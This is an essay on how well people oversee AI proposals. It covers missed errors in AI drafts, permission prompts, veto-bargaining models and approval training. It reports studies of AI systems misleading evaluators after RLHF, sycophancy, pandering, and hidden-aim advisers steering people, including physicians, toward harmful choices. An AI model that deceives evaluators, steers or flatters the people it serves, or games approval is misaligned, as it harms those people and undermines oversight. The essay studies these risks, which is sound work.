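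In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors in the AI's drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's drafts, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Since 22% of the drafts contained an error, rarity within the test can't explain this result. The doctors may have brought expectations from their ordinary work, or the mostly sound drafts may have made them less vigilant, as Biro and colleagues suggest. The drafts were also fluent and plausible. Only five doctors dealt with the child's emergency, for which the draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses. To catch that error, a doctor had to think of a diagnosis that the draft didn't mention, just as the head teacher has to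 remember the breakfast club when none of her four letters mentions it.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. Counting edits would therefore overstate how carefully the doctors checked, just as counting refusals overstates how carefully people check permission prompts.

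All the doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these mistakes they would have made writing on their own. They probably wouldn't have copied a misspelled medicine name, but a busy doctor might have mistaken the child's symptoms for a stomach bug even without a draft.

Catching one-third of faulty messages is still worth a good deal. With the earlier values for p, L, f and G, the formula values the veto at about 0.14 points per message before subtracting the doctor's time, and a missed emergency probably does far more damage than 50 points. But six or seven of every ten faulty messages still reach the patient, so a review can easily be worth the doctor's time without making the system safe.

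### Changing the question

If people miss errors because a prompt doesn't show them what matters, a different prompt might help. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that letting users set their own rules made protection worse. People who had first written rules about what an agent could do, and when it had to ask, approved 66.8% of its requests to do more than its task required. People with ordinary prompts approved 40.3%.

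Most of the damage came from live approvals rather than badly written rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through under users' own rules, users had approved 133 when the agent asked, and only 15 had run automatically. Those users saw fewer prompts about unwanted actions, so the number of these prompts is unlikely to explain the result. Perhaps people who have written a rule feel they have already dealt with the risk.

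People catch more unsafe requests when the approval prompt spells out the consequences. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with actions that look harmless one at a time but together do something the user has forbidden. People refused 45.0% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 75.8% when the prompt spelled out the consequences. They also refused more legitimate requests, 14.2% compared with 8.3%.

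Both catch rates are far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, where testers encountered one dangerous command in a long session. With 1% of requests unsafe, L = 50 and G = 1, the new prompt raises the value of the veto from 0.14 to 0.24 points per request. If unsafe requests are rarer than about 1 in 260, the conventional prompt does better, because the new prompt's additional wrong refusals lose more points than its additional catches save.

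## Who sets the menu and what happens after a refusal

If the head teacher refuses every letter, she gets the fallback, so her veto protects her only from options worse than the fallback. If the proposer has its own aims and knows how bad the fallback is for her, her veto may gain her nothing.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes this situation for public spending. An official proposes one budget to the voters, and if they reject it, a fallback budget takes effect. The same reasoning applies when one person chooses. Suppose the head teacher asks her assistant for a plan to help pupils settle into their new schools. The company that owns the assistant also sells tutoring, and it wants the school to buy 30 hours per pupil. She thinks 10 is right, and an hour too many is as bad for her as an hour too few. If she refuses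 the plan, the pupils get no tutoring.

A 20-hour plan is 10 hours too many and no tutoring is 10 hours too few, so 20 hours is the most she will accept. A company that knows this offers 20, and she gains nothing over refusing. In general, its best offer is

offer = 2 × her ideal − fallback

up to the 30 hours it wants. If a charity would provide 4 hours anyway, the company can offer only 16, and if the charity would provide 8, it can offer only 12. She always ends up exactly as far from her ideal as the fallback is. She does better than the fallback only if her ideal is above 15. If she wants 18 hours, for example, the company offers 30, which is 12 too many but still better for her than none.

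The worse the fallback, the more the proposer can get. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one, although the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. They also predicted, but had not yet tested, that school budgets in Oregon would be higher in districts with a low legal fallback, which depended on what the district had spent in 1916.

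If the head teacher rejects the assistant's drafts, she usually writes the letter herself. If she has only an hour left, or is out of practice because the assistant has written her letters for two years, she will accept a worse draft than she otherwise would.

### A proposer that doesn't know her ideal

Suppose the company thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants 4 hours of tutoring and a 40% chance that she wants 10. If it knew which, it would offer 8 hours in the first case and 20 in the second, and sell 12.8 hours on average. If it doesn't know and makes a single offer, it can offer 8, which she will accept either way, or 20, which she will accept 40% of the time. Either offer sells 8 hours on average.

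The company does better by offering a menu of 8 and 12 hours. If the head teacher wants 4 hours, she takes the 8-hour plan. If she wants 10, both plans are equally good for her, and the company can make the 12-hour plan very slightly shorter so that she prefers it. The company then sells about 9.6 hours on average. A head teacher who wants 10 hours ends up 2 hours from her ideal, whereas a company that knew her ideal would have left her 10 hours away.

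*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) works out the proposer's best menu when the chooser's ideal could take many values. Sometimes the best menu is *full delegation*, which lets the chooser pick anything between the fallback and the proposer's ideal. In the example, she could pick any number of hours from 0 to 30, so she would get her ideal of 10. Full delegation is best for the proposer if lower ideals are more common than higher ones throughout that range, or if the proposer is sufficiently risk-averse.

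Suppose the company removes the plans between 8 and 12 hours. People who want 9 hours then move down to 8, and people who want 11 move up to 12. If more people want 9 than 11, the company loses more than it gains. If more people want 11 and the company cares only about average sales, it gains by removing the plans. When longer plans are more popular throughout the range, such a company does best by offering only the 30-hour plan. So a company that doesn't know each person's ideal won't always offer many plans.

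Between these extremes, the best menu often includes everything above some minimum. In one of Kartik and colleagues' examples, the likely ideals center on the equivalent of 13.5 hours here. As the proposer becomes more certain of the ideal, the minimum rises toward 27 hours, which is what it would offer someone it knew wanted 13.5.

### What approval training changes

Neither model is about AI, but together they suggest a problem with approval training. The head teacher got a good menu because the company didn't know what she would accept, but the company can learn this from a record of her past choices. As the assistant's predictions of her choices improve, the company can drop the options it had included only to avoid a refusal. This is an inference from the models, not a finding about any actual assistant.

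The problem arises only if the proposer or its owner has aims of its own. If the company just wants her to have the right amount of tutoring, better predictions help it offer 10 hours, and she has no reason to hide her ideal.

The kind of approval the developers train on may also matter. If she rates plans, she will give a 20-hour plan a low score, which pulls the assistant back toward 10 hours. If the developers record only whether she accepted, every plan up to 20 hours counts as a success, and even a slight bias toward the owner's interests could move the offer to 20.

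Kartik and colleagues apply their model to a salesperson who earns more on better products and decides which ones to show. They find that every customer is at least as well off when no customer reveals how much they value quality as when every customer does. But the customers who value quality least may gain from revealing only that they belong to that group, because the salesperson then shows them cheaper products.

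The head teacher can usually improve her drafts by sharing her private knowledge with the assistant, such as the funeral. She should be more careful about revealing the most she would accept to a company that sells tutoring.

### Refusing and asking again

An assistant can make another offer after a refusal, so the head teacher might turn down 20 hours of tutoring and hold out for fewer. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) studies a proposer who can keep making offers but can't commit to future ones. In its two-type example, converted to tutoring hours, the head teacher wants either 10 or 18 hours. Both sides are patient, so delay matters little to them.

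In one pattern, the company starts with a high offer and lowers it. A head teacher who wants 18 hours expects the offer to fall to 20 and waits, so the company sells about 20 hours whether she wants 10 or 18. In the other pattern, which Ali and colleagues call *leapfrogging*, the company first offers about 6 hours. If she wants 10, she accepts because she expects the next offer to be 30. If she wants 18, she refuses, since 6 and 30 are equally far from her ideal. The company learns from her refusal that she wants 18, so it offers 30 and has no reason to go lower.

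| Her ideal | Distance from ideal with no tutoring | With falling offers | With leapfrogging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 18 hours | 18 | 2 | 12 |

Leapfrogging benefits the company if the chance that she wants 18 hours is above about 58%. At 70%, the company sells 22.8 hours on average instead of 20. Both patterns can be stable, so the model doesn't predict whether asking again will help her. It does show that a refusal gives the proposer information, which a proposer with its own aims can use against her.

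Repeated offers can leave a group worse off. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) study a proposer who keeps putting new policies to a vote, each against whatever the voters last approved. If the voters' preferences meet a certain condition, the proposer gets its favorite outcome whatever the original fallback was. A veto may therefore protect a board of governors less than it appears to when the board votes on one plan after another.

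### Committing to an acceptance rule

The head teacher would do better if she could commit to refusing any plan with more than 10 hours. The company would then offer 10, because it prefers that to selling nothing. But the rule is hard to keep, because if the company offers 12 anyway, she would rather accept than have no tutoring.

*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) studies a chooser who can't see what the proposer has found. She announces the lowest value she will accept. The proposer then examines n options and shows her one, and if she refuses it, both sides get nothing. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that a suitable threshold gives her, on average, at least half of what she would get by seeing all n options and picking the best, however different the proposer's aims are.

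Suppose the assistant writes four letters, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 points to her. If she could read them all, the best would be worth 8 points on average. The table shows what she gets if she sees only one.

| Lowest value she accepts | Proposer shows the worst letter she will accept | Proposer's preferences are unrelated to hers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
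| 8.4 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The proof's threshold is the value that the best of the n options has an even chance of beating, which is 8.4 here. The proof compares her result with the best option in two parts.

- Half the time, at least one option meets the threshold, and she then gets at least the threshold value. On average this gives her at least half the threshold.
- For any given option, there is at least an even chance that none of the others meets the threshold. If only that option does, the proposer has to show it. She therefore also gets, on average, at least half the total amount by which options exceed the threshold.

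The best option can't be worth more than the threshold plus that total, so she gets at least half its average value. No rule of this kind can guarantee more than half, but a different threshold can do much better in a particular case, as 6 does here. If the two sides' preferences are unrelated and no single value has a positive probability, the guarantee rises to about 63%.

To set the threshold, she needs to know how many options the proposer examined and how their value to her is likely to vary, but not what the proposer wants. This is an advantage with AI systems. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that classic models of delegation unrealistically assume that the person knows the system's bias.

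Kleinberg and Kleinberg also prove that any more elaborate arrangement can be matched by some rule for accepting a single proposal. A proposer with its own aims can fill a menu with options that suit it, so a longer menu does not by itself protect the person choosing.

The guarantee depends on her being able to judge what the proposed option is worth. If she misses the false statement in letter D, the letter may pass her threshold, so the rule works less well when she catches fewer false statements. She also has to follow the rule even when that means refusing a letter worth 8 points and getting nothing.

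The guarantee also depends on how the proposer searches. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) reports that when examining options is costly, no fixed share can be guaranteed in general, but one can be guaranteed if each option either fails or works with a known value. In *Delegated Online Search* (2022), the proposer must present options as they turn up. With k proposals over n rounds, the chooser is guaranteed only a share on the order of k/n, which is small if the assistant can propose 4 letters out of 64.

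### An adviser that wants its advice taken

An assistant that gains only when the head teacher takes one of the options may give her bad advice even if it ranks them as she does. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, give an example that fits her case. Suppose she can announce the closure at a public meeting, worth either 1 or 7 points with equal probability, or by letter, worth either 4 or 6 with equal probability. Only the assistant knows the actual values. They agree on which option is better, but her fallback is worth something to her and nothing to the assistant.

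If the assistant is honest, it recommends the meeting only when the meeting is worth 7. When it recommends the letter, the letter is worth 5 on average. As long as her fallback is worth no more than 5, she can follow all its advice and get 6 points on average.

If her fallback is worth 5.5, she would refuse the letter whenever the assistant honestly recommended it. The assistant then has a reason to recommend the meeting even when it is worse. In equilibrium, she always accepts the meeting but accepts the letter only a quarter of the time. When the meeting is worth 1 and the letter 4, the assistant recommends the meeting two-thirds of the time. She gets 5.5 points on average, the same as her fallback.

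Che and colleagues call this *pandering*. The assistant favors the meeting even though it is worth less on average than the letter (4 points compared with 5). An honest recommendation of the meeting would mean it was worth 7, so the meeting looks better once the assistant has recommended it.

In this example, a better fallback makes her worse off, which never happens in Romer and Rosenthal's model. She would do better without a veto, because an assistant that made the decision itself would choose the better option and give her 6 points. With a fallback of 5.5, she can get about 6.2 points by committing in advance to always accept the meeting and to accept the letter a quarter of the time. Recommending a 4-point letter is then worth 1 point on average to the assistant, the same as recommending a 1-point meeting, so it loses nothing by being honest. If she accepted the letter slightly more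 often, the assistant would gain by being honest.

Che and colleagues note that the problem would be trivial if the decision maker could see the recommended option's value. Approval training could produce this kind of pandering if it rewards an assistant when its proposal is accepted but not when the proposal is rightly refused. The risk is greatest when the decision maker can't judge the options herself, as with a legal claim.

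### What each power adds

We can use the tutoring example to compare what she can do besides picking a proposal. She wants 10 hours, the company wants 30 and knows her ideal, and the fallback is 0.

| What she can do | Hours she gets | Distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Only pick from the menu | 30 | 20 |
| Refuse | 20 | 10 |
| Refuse, with a binding limit of 12 hours | 12 | 2 |
| Amend the plan freely | 10 | 0 |
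| Require a plan with at most 12 hours | 12 | 2 |
| Consult a second proposer that also wants 30 hours | 20 | 10 |
| Consult a second proposer that wants 0 hours | 10 | 0 |

If she has to pick something, the company shows her only the 30-hour plan, which leaves her worse off than if she had never asked. Refusing the plan gives her the value of the fallback instead.

If she can amend the plan as much as she likes, she gets exactly what she wants. If she has time to cut only 5 hours, a company that expects this can offer 25, and she again ends up with 20. Small edits therefore help her little against a proposer that plans for them, but they help more when the proposer has made a mistake, such as leaving out the breakfast club.

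Asking for a plan with a stated property works like a binding limit if the proposer has to comply and the chooser can check the result. She can count hours, but if she asks for a "balanced" letter, the proposer has a lot of freedom to decide what that means. A threat that doesn't bind her is weaker. Kartik and colleagues discuss an earlier model in which the chooser can threaten a veto before the proposer makes an offer. The threat can win a compromise because the proposer learns something about her ideal from it, but a company that already knows her ideal learns nothing and still offers 20.

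A second proposer helps if its aims give it a reason to compete with the first. Suppose it wants no tutoring at all. If the company offers 20 hours, the second proposer can win with a 1-hour plan, which is only 9 hours from her ideal. The company then has to offer fewer than 19, and each keeps moving closer to her ideal until both offer 10. A rival tutoring company that earns money only from its own sales would also undercut the first, but a second assistant with the same owner has no reason to.

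Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition would remove the proposer's power. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove that it can for AI systems that advise a user. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the systems' aims comes close to the user's. In their example, a doctor consults AI assistants owned by different drug companies, and each assistant favors its owner's drugs. If all the companies take part, their biases cancel out, and the average of their aims matches the doctor's. Under further conditions on what the assistants can tell her, the doctor does about as well in equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant.

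Collina and colleagues tested the condition on ethical judgments, film ratings and opinion polls. The best weighted mix of models matched the target much better than any single model did. They fitted the mix to the target, so the tests show that the condition can hold, but they don't show that real companies would compete as the theory assumes. In two of the tests, the models differed only in how the researchers worded the prompt. Real owners may share a bias. If every available assistant belongs to a company that wants to sell more tutoring, no average of the assistants' aims will match the head teacher's.

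Competition can also fail if one proposer is much more powerful than the rest. *ALIGN* (2026) proves that several competing agents can serve a person better than one, but assumes that each generates the same number of candidate answers. Without that kind of restriction, a dominant agent with different aims could leave the person with almost no benefit, even when much better answers exist.

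## When the proposals shape the judgment of the person choosing

In the tutoring example, the head teacher knew she wanted 10 hours, and the company could exploit only what she would accept. A proposer can also affect how she judges the options, and her choice can then fail in two ways.

The head teacher may have a *shared blind spot* with the people whose choices trained the assistant. Letter D states its false claim about school places clearly and confidently, which readers who don't know the law tend to like. If such readers supplied the training data, the assistant learned to write sentences like that one because they approved of them, and the head teacher will probably approve of this one for the same reason.

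The assistant may also *steer* her while she is choosing. Suppose it puts letter C first and explains why a head teacher should defend a closure. She agrees and sends it, but she would have picked letter A if a colleague had handed her the same four letters without comment.

If the colleague approves of letter D whoever hands it to her, the presentation isn't the problem, and hiding the assistant's ranking won't help. If her pick changes when the assistant's comments are removed, the comments influenced her choice. This is *deferral*, which means taking an option because the proposer favors it. Deferral can be sensible when the proposer knows more than she does, but it means her choice is no longer a separate judgment.

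### Errors that approval training leaves behind

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared language models before and after training on human feedback. The models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs, and people had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was right. After training, the models were better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The judges accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, but training rewarded approval, and some of the easiest ways to gain approval did not require a correct answer.

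*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* traces this to the method itself, which rewards outputs for their effect on evaluators' preferences. But a blind spot can become a problem even if training never makes the hidden errors more common. Suppose that among 1,000 letters, 50 contain an error that is plain on the page and another 50 contain one that a reader can find only by checking a source. The head teacher catches 70% of the plain errors and none of the others, so she catches 35 of the 100 bad letters. Developers then train the assistant on the choices of people like her, which removes 45 of the plain errors. Although she reads as well as before, she now catches only three or four of the 55 bad letters that remain, or about 6%.

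An October 2026 experiment shows that people's errors divide roughly in this way. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour to complete a task the company had used in hiring data scientists. They had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, working with an AI agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Participants were told in the instructions that the data didn't record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute for that record.

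When given only the instructions, the agent tended to do this circularly. It might, for example, define employees who send few messages as likely to leave, then use the number of messages to predict who is likely to leave. The model appears to be right at least 90% of the time, but only because its predictions are based on the same data that defined the answer. Of the 15 notebooks that contained a trained model, 11 had this flaw, and none of the 11 people who submitted them noticed. They should have been suspicious of the high accuracy, but it also made the work look finished.

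Participants then reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed analysis without AI. More than half spotted most of the errors stated in the text, and 70% caught one that wrongly excluded a group of people from the analysis. Almost nobody caught errors that required checking a claim against the evidence. For example, all 20 participants missed that the analysis reported correlations of almost exactly zero and then explained what a negative correlation would mean.

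A person whose agent checks its own work may have the same trouble. Two participants asked for such checks. One had agents criticize each other, and the other asked whether the notebook met every requirement. Both notebooks were complete, but no one caught the circular definition in either case.

The experiment doesn't show that approval training caused the flaw, since Ma, Koedinger and colleagues didn't compare the model with a version without it. Wen and colleagues made that comparison, but with models that are now old. The recent evidence therefore shows that people working with a current model overlook serious flaws in convincing work, but it is less clear how much approval training adds to the problem in current models.

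### Pleasing the reader

A proposer can also create a blind spot for one person by learning what she likes to believe. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes two forms of *sycophancy*, in which an assistant tells users what it predicts they want to hear. The obvious form is too much agreement. In the subtler form, *perspective mirroring*, the assistant adopts the user's way of looking at a question and plays down evidence that doesn't fit it. If the head teacher's assistant has learned that she thinks the closure is sensible, its summary of parents' emails might give little space to the angry ones. She would then choose a letter based on that summary, with no sign that anything was missing.

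*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models an AI that has more information than the person it advises and whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the person feels. It tilts its advice toward what the person would like to be true. People who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information, and even those who understand it and can correct for the predictable part learn less, because the advice also responds less to the facts.

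Suppose the head teacher wants to hear that parents are calm. If the assistant always overstates their calm by the same amount, she can correct for it. But if it reports 8 out of 10 both when the truth is 6 and when the truth is 8, she can't work out which is true. Knowing that the assistant is trained to please her therefore only partly protects her.

### The coin-flip trial

The best evidence on steering comes from a randomized trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. The company's post, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), examines whether experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin give the full account in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* In the trial, 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had, analyzed data with Claude Code.

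The data came from an invented farming cooperative that offers its members a subsidized advisory service. Its board was deciding whether to extend the service to every farm or close it, and would extend it if the service raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board hadn't defined productivity. Each analyst had to make four analytical decisions and then a recommendation, with a reasonable case for either option each time.

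| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in enrolled farms and other farms | Levels in enrolled farms and other farms, adjusted for their differences |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By how much they produce |
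| What to recommend | Extend the service | Close it |

According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, each of these decisions could move the estimated effect by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to argue for that option honestly, falsify nothing, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

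The analysts chose the option the agent favored in 86% of the analytical decisions. Without the agent's influence, they would have done so 50% of the time, since the coin had no connection with the merits. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative (86% compared with 14%). If nobody chose an option just to contradict the agent, the coin determined 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analysts decided for themselves and matched the coin half the time by chance.

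This also limits how much of the analysis came from the analysts. If the agent's preferred option is already known, a choice that matches it 86% of the time adds only about 0.58 bits of information, while a free choice between the two options could add 1 bit. Over the four decisions, the analysts supplied at most about 2.3 of the 4 possible bits, and some of that may have been chance.

Having a view beforehand helped only somewhat. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other one. The agent's opposition raised the chance of switching by 53 percentage points, from about 7% when the agent supported the analyst's side.

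### What the analysts remembered

The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Asking the analysts for their reasons would have revealed little to an organization about how much the agent had influenced them.

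Analysts' confidence also did not reveal whether they were simply following the agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German summary of the trial, reports that analysts who followed the agent on every decision were as sure of their recommendations as everyone else. It also reports that the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one in 77% of decisions. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

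Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along with the agent. The difference matters for the head teacher, though a record of her picks would look the same in both cases. If the assistant's arguments persuade her to defend the closure, she will stand by letter C at the parents' meeting, but if she picks it to avoid another half hour of arguing with the assistant, she may regret it by the next morning.

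### The recommendation itself

The agent had less direct influence over whether analysts recommended extending the service. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation when the agent supported it, but this difference could have arisen by chance (p = 0.069, where researchers usually require less than 0.05). Recommendations that contradicted the analyst's own estimate became 23 points more common, but it isn't clear that the agent caused this either (p = 0.110). Each analyst made only one recommendation but four analytical decisions, so the trial was less able to detect an effect on recommendations.

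The agent could still affect the recommendation through the earlier steps. In an analysis that Herdagdelen and colleagues label exploratory, the positions the coin had assigned to the agent correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could resist the agent's final advice and still reach the conclusion those positions favored, because they had already influenced what she measured and which farms she counted.

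A head teacher could arrive at letter C in the same way. Before drafting anything, her AI assistant might ask whether to begin the letter with the reasons for the closure or with the arrangements, and whether to include the council's budget figures. It recommends the reasons and the figures, and she agrees because both suggestions are sensible. The four drafts she then sees all defend the closure, though nobody has asked her whether the letter should defend it.

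### Whether deferring was a mistake

Both options were defensible in every decision, so the analysts didn't make errors by following the agent. They may have done better work with it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, compares them with 11 analysts who worked without the agent. Serious flaws in method or code affected the work of about 6 of the 11 analysts without the agent (55%) and about 3 of the 50 with it (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

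The gap is large, but we can't attribute all of it to the agent, because the 11 had chosen not to use it and may have differed from the others in skill or habits. Still, a head teacher who responds to the trial by writing every letter herself might avoid an influence she hasn't noticed but make mistakes her assistant would have prevented.

Deferral does more damage when many people use the same agent. KIberblick reports that in a check with no assigned positions, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose two analysts at different firms face the same four analytical decisions, each with two options. If each analyst were equally likely to choose either option without the agent, they would agree on all four decisions about 6% of the time. If each followed the same agent 86% of the time, they would agree on all four about 33% of the time. Someone who read both reports would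 think two experts had confirmed each other, although most of the agreement would come from the agent recommending the same choices to both.

Agents can have such habits without hidden instructions. Slama, Souly and colleagues examined five leading language models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* and found that the models' donation advice matched their own preferences between recipients, though no one had told them to act on those preferences. The coin made the agent's influence measurable because it separated what the agent favored from what the evidence supported, which are mixed together in ordinary use.

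The trial's design limits how far its results apply. Herdagdelen and colleagues told the agent to take a side, whereas an ordinary assistant might lay out both. They used a single task with invented data, and registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The analysts knew the methods but not the field, and had no stake in the cooperative. The head teacher knows her school and has to face the parents, so she may defer less than the analysts did on whether to defend the closure, but just as much on how to describe the council's legal duties.

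### Advisers with a hidden aim

The agent in the trial argued honestly for reasonable options, whereas *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied advisers that promoted bad options. *PNAS* published the experiment in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes that version.

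The 233 participants faced everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options. One was best in the circumstances, and the other three had recognizable faults, such as locking the buyer into a subscription or blaming oneself for the fight. Participants rated the options, talked to one of three kinds of AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

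- A neutral adviser had no hidden aim.
- A second adviser had secret instructions to promote one of the bad options. Its instructions gave it 100 points if the user ended up preferring that option, 50 for another bad one and 0 for the best.
- A third had the same aim and a list of established techniques for influencing people.

The advisers with a hidden aim multiplied people's odds of preferring a bad option by roughly five to eight. For example, if 20% of people would otherwise prefer a bad option, multiplying the odds by five raises the share to 56%. The largest shift was 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. The hidden aim was enough to produce the effect, since the list of techniques made no reliable difference.

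Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, depending on the adviser and the kind of decision. The figures for the neutral adviser were 97.5% for financial decisions and 87.2% for emotional ones. Developers collect ratings like these for approval training, so a system trained on them would mostly be rewarded for steering people this way. This is an inference, because Sabour and colleagues set the advisers' aim through instructions and did no training.

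The decisions were hypothetical, and some participants noticed on their own that the adviser might have another motive. But professionals also followed bad advice in a study closer to their work. In Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues' *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), 225 physicians who worked in neurocritical care made decisions about diagnosis and treatment on anonymized cases from that field. Each used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer them toward correct decisions and the other toward harmful ones. A panel of experts had decided in advance which decisions were correct and which were harmful.

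| | Steered toward correct decisions | Steered toward harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering. The study compared a helpful AI with a harmful one, so it doesn't show how well the physicians would have decided alone. It does rule out one reassuring reading of the coin-flip trial, that experts defer only when their choice makes no difference.

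### Advice that changed nothing

People don't always follow AI advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after talking to an AI chatbot, after talking to another person, or with no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often, yet donations did not differ between the three groups.

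One explanation is that people have settled views about giving and change them less readily than a view about how to weight farms. Another is that the effects canceled out. If some chatbots encouraged people to give more and others less, the average could stay the same even though many people changed their minds. Using a coin flip to decide which way the adviser pushes avoids this problem, since researchers can compare each person's choice with that direction. Cheung's result is a good reason not to infer influence from how convincing an adviser seems, but it's weaker evidence that there was no influence.

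### Whether expertise protects the chooser

Expertise may not make people defer less. In the coin-flip trial, according to IT之家, research experience, self-rated skill, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. Barrit and colleagues also found no clear protection from clinical experience. The Transmitter recounts a study in which researchers gave real estate agents listings with altered prices. The agents' valuations followed the listed price as closely as students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgment.

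To see what experts do differently, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues recorded participants thinking aloud, then asked them how their model worked. The eight participants with the most data science experience scored 51% on average for understanding their own work. The researchers could score ten of the other twelve, who averaged 22%. But three of the eight scored zero. One of those three had handed the task to several agents at once, hadn't looked at what they were doing, and ran out of time before reading the result. Expertise made it possible to understand the work, but only for participants who stayed involved.

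Staying involved took time, and the seven participants who understood their work best had notebooks that were only 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven whose understanding the researchers scored. Only four participants, all experts, reviewed the agent's work critically. Their notebooks were 16% complete on average, compared with 79% for participants who reviewed the work superficially. A manager who saw only the notebooks would probably have preferred those of the superficial reviewers.

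Participants also misjudged how involved they were. Before the session, they rated on a five-point scale how much they leave to AI, and the researchers later rated what they had done. Seven of the twelve less experienced participants claimed more involvement than they showed, and none claimed less. People who trusted AI more were much more confident in their results, but their results were no better.

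The study included only 20 people from one company, so these figures are suggestive at best, and half an hour was too short for anyone to finish the task well. Anthropic's research on how people use Claude Code draws on much more data and is more favorable to experts. It finds that people who know the subject succeed more often and recover more easily from errors and misunderstandings. The two findings can both be true, because an expert will see that something has gone wrong when a program fails, but the circular models ran without trouble and their reported accuracy was excellent.

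The head teacher's twelve years of experience should help most when a letter clashes with something she knows, as letter B does. It will help less with a letter that reads smoothly but contains an error outside her field.

### Stating a view first

One proposed way to reduce deferral is for the chooser to settle on a view before the proposer speaks. The coin-flip trial offers some indirect evidence that this helps. The agent still had a great deal of influence on analysts who had already taken a side, but less than it had overall. Its position changed the chance of each choice by about 53 percentage points among these analysts, compared with 72 over all decisions. Stating a view may have contributed less than the 19-point difference, because analysts who spoke up early may have had firmer views to begin with.

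In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, every participant rated the options before talking to an adviser, and the advisers still shifted participants' preferences by up to 38 points. The experiment had no group that skipped the first rating, so we can't tell whether rating first reduced the shift, but it did make the shift visible. Writing down a first view may be more useful for showing how much someone's preferences have changed than for preventing the change.

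Such a record needs careful reading, because the head teacher may have good reasons to change her mind. A draft can remind her of the funeral or show her a form of letter she had never considered. *Advice from artificial intelligence* reviews research in which people give most weight to advice that is neither very close to nor very far from their first estimate, which is often reasonable. The shifts in the coin-flip trial were worrying because their direction depended on the coin, and equally good arguments would have moved the same people the other way if it had landed differently.

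It also matters whether the person choosing tells the assistant her view. *Do we advise as one likes?* describes an *alignment bias* in human advisers, who tend to recommend what the other person has already said they prefer. Someone who hears that a friend likes the red tie, for example, is likely to recommend it. Training for approval gives an assistant at least as strong an incentive to do the same.

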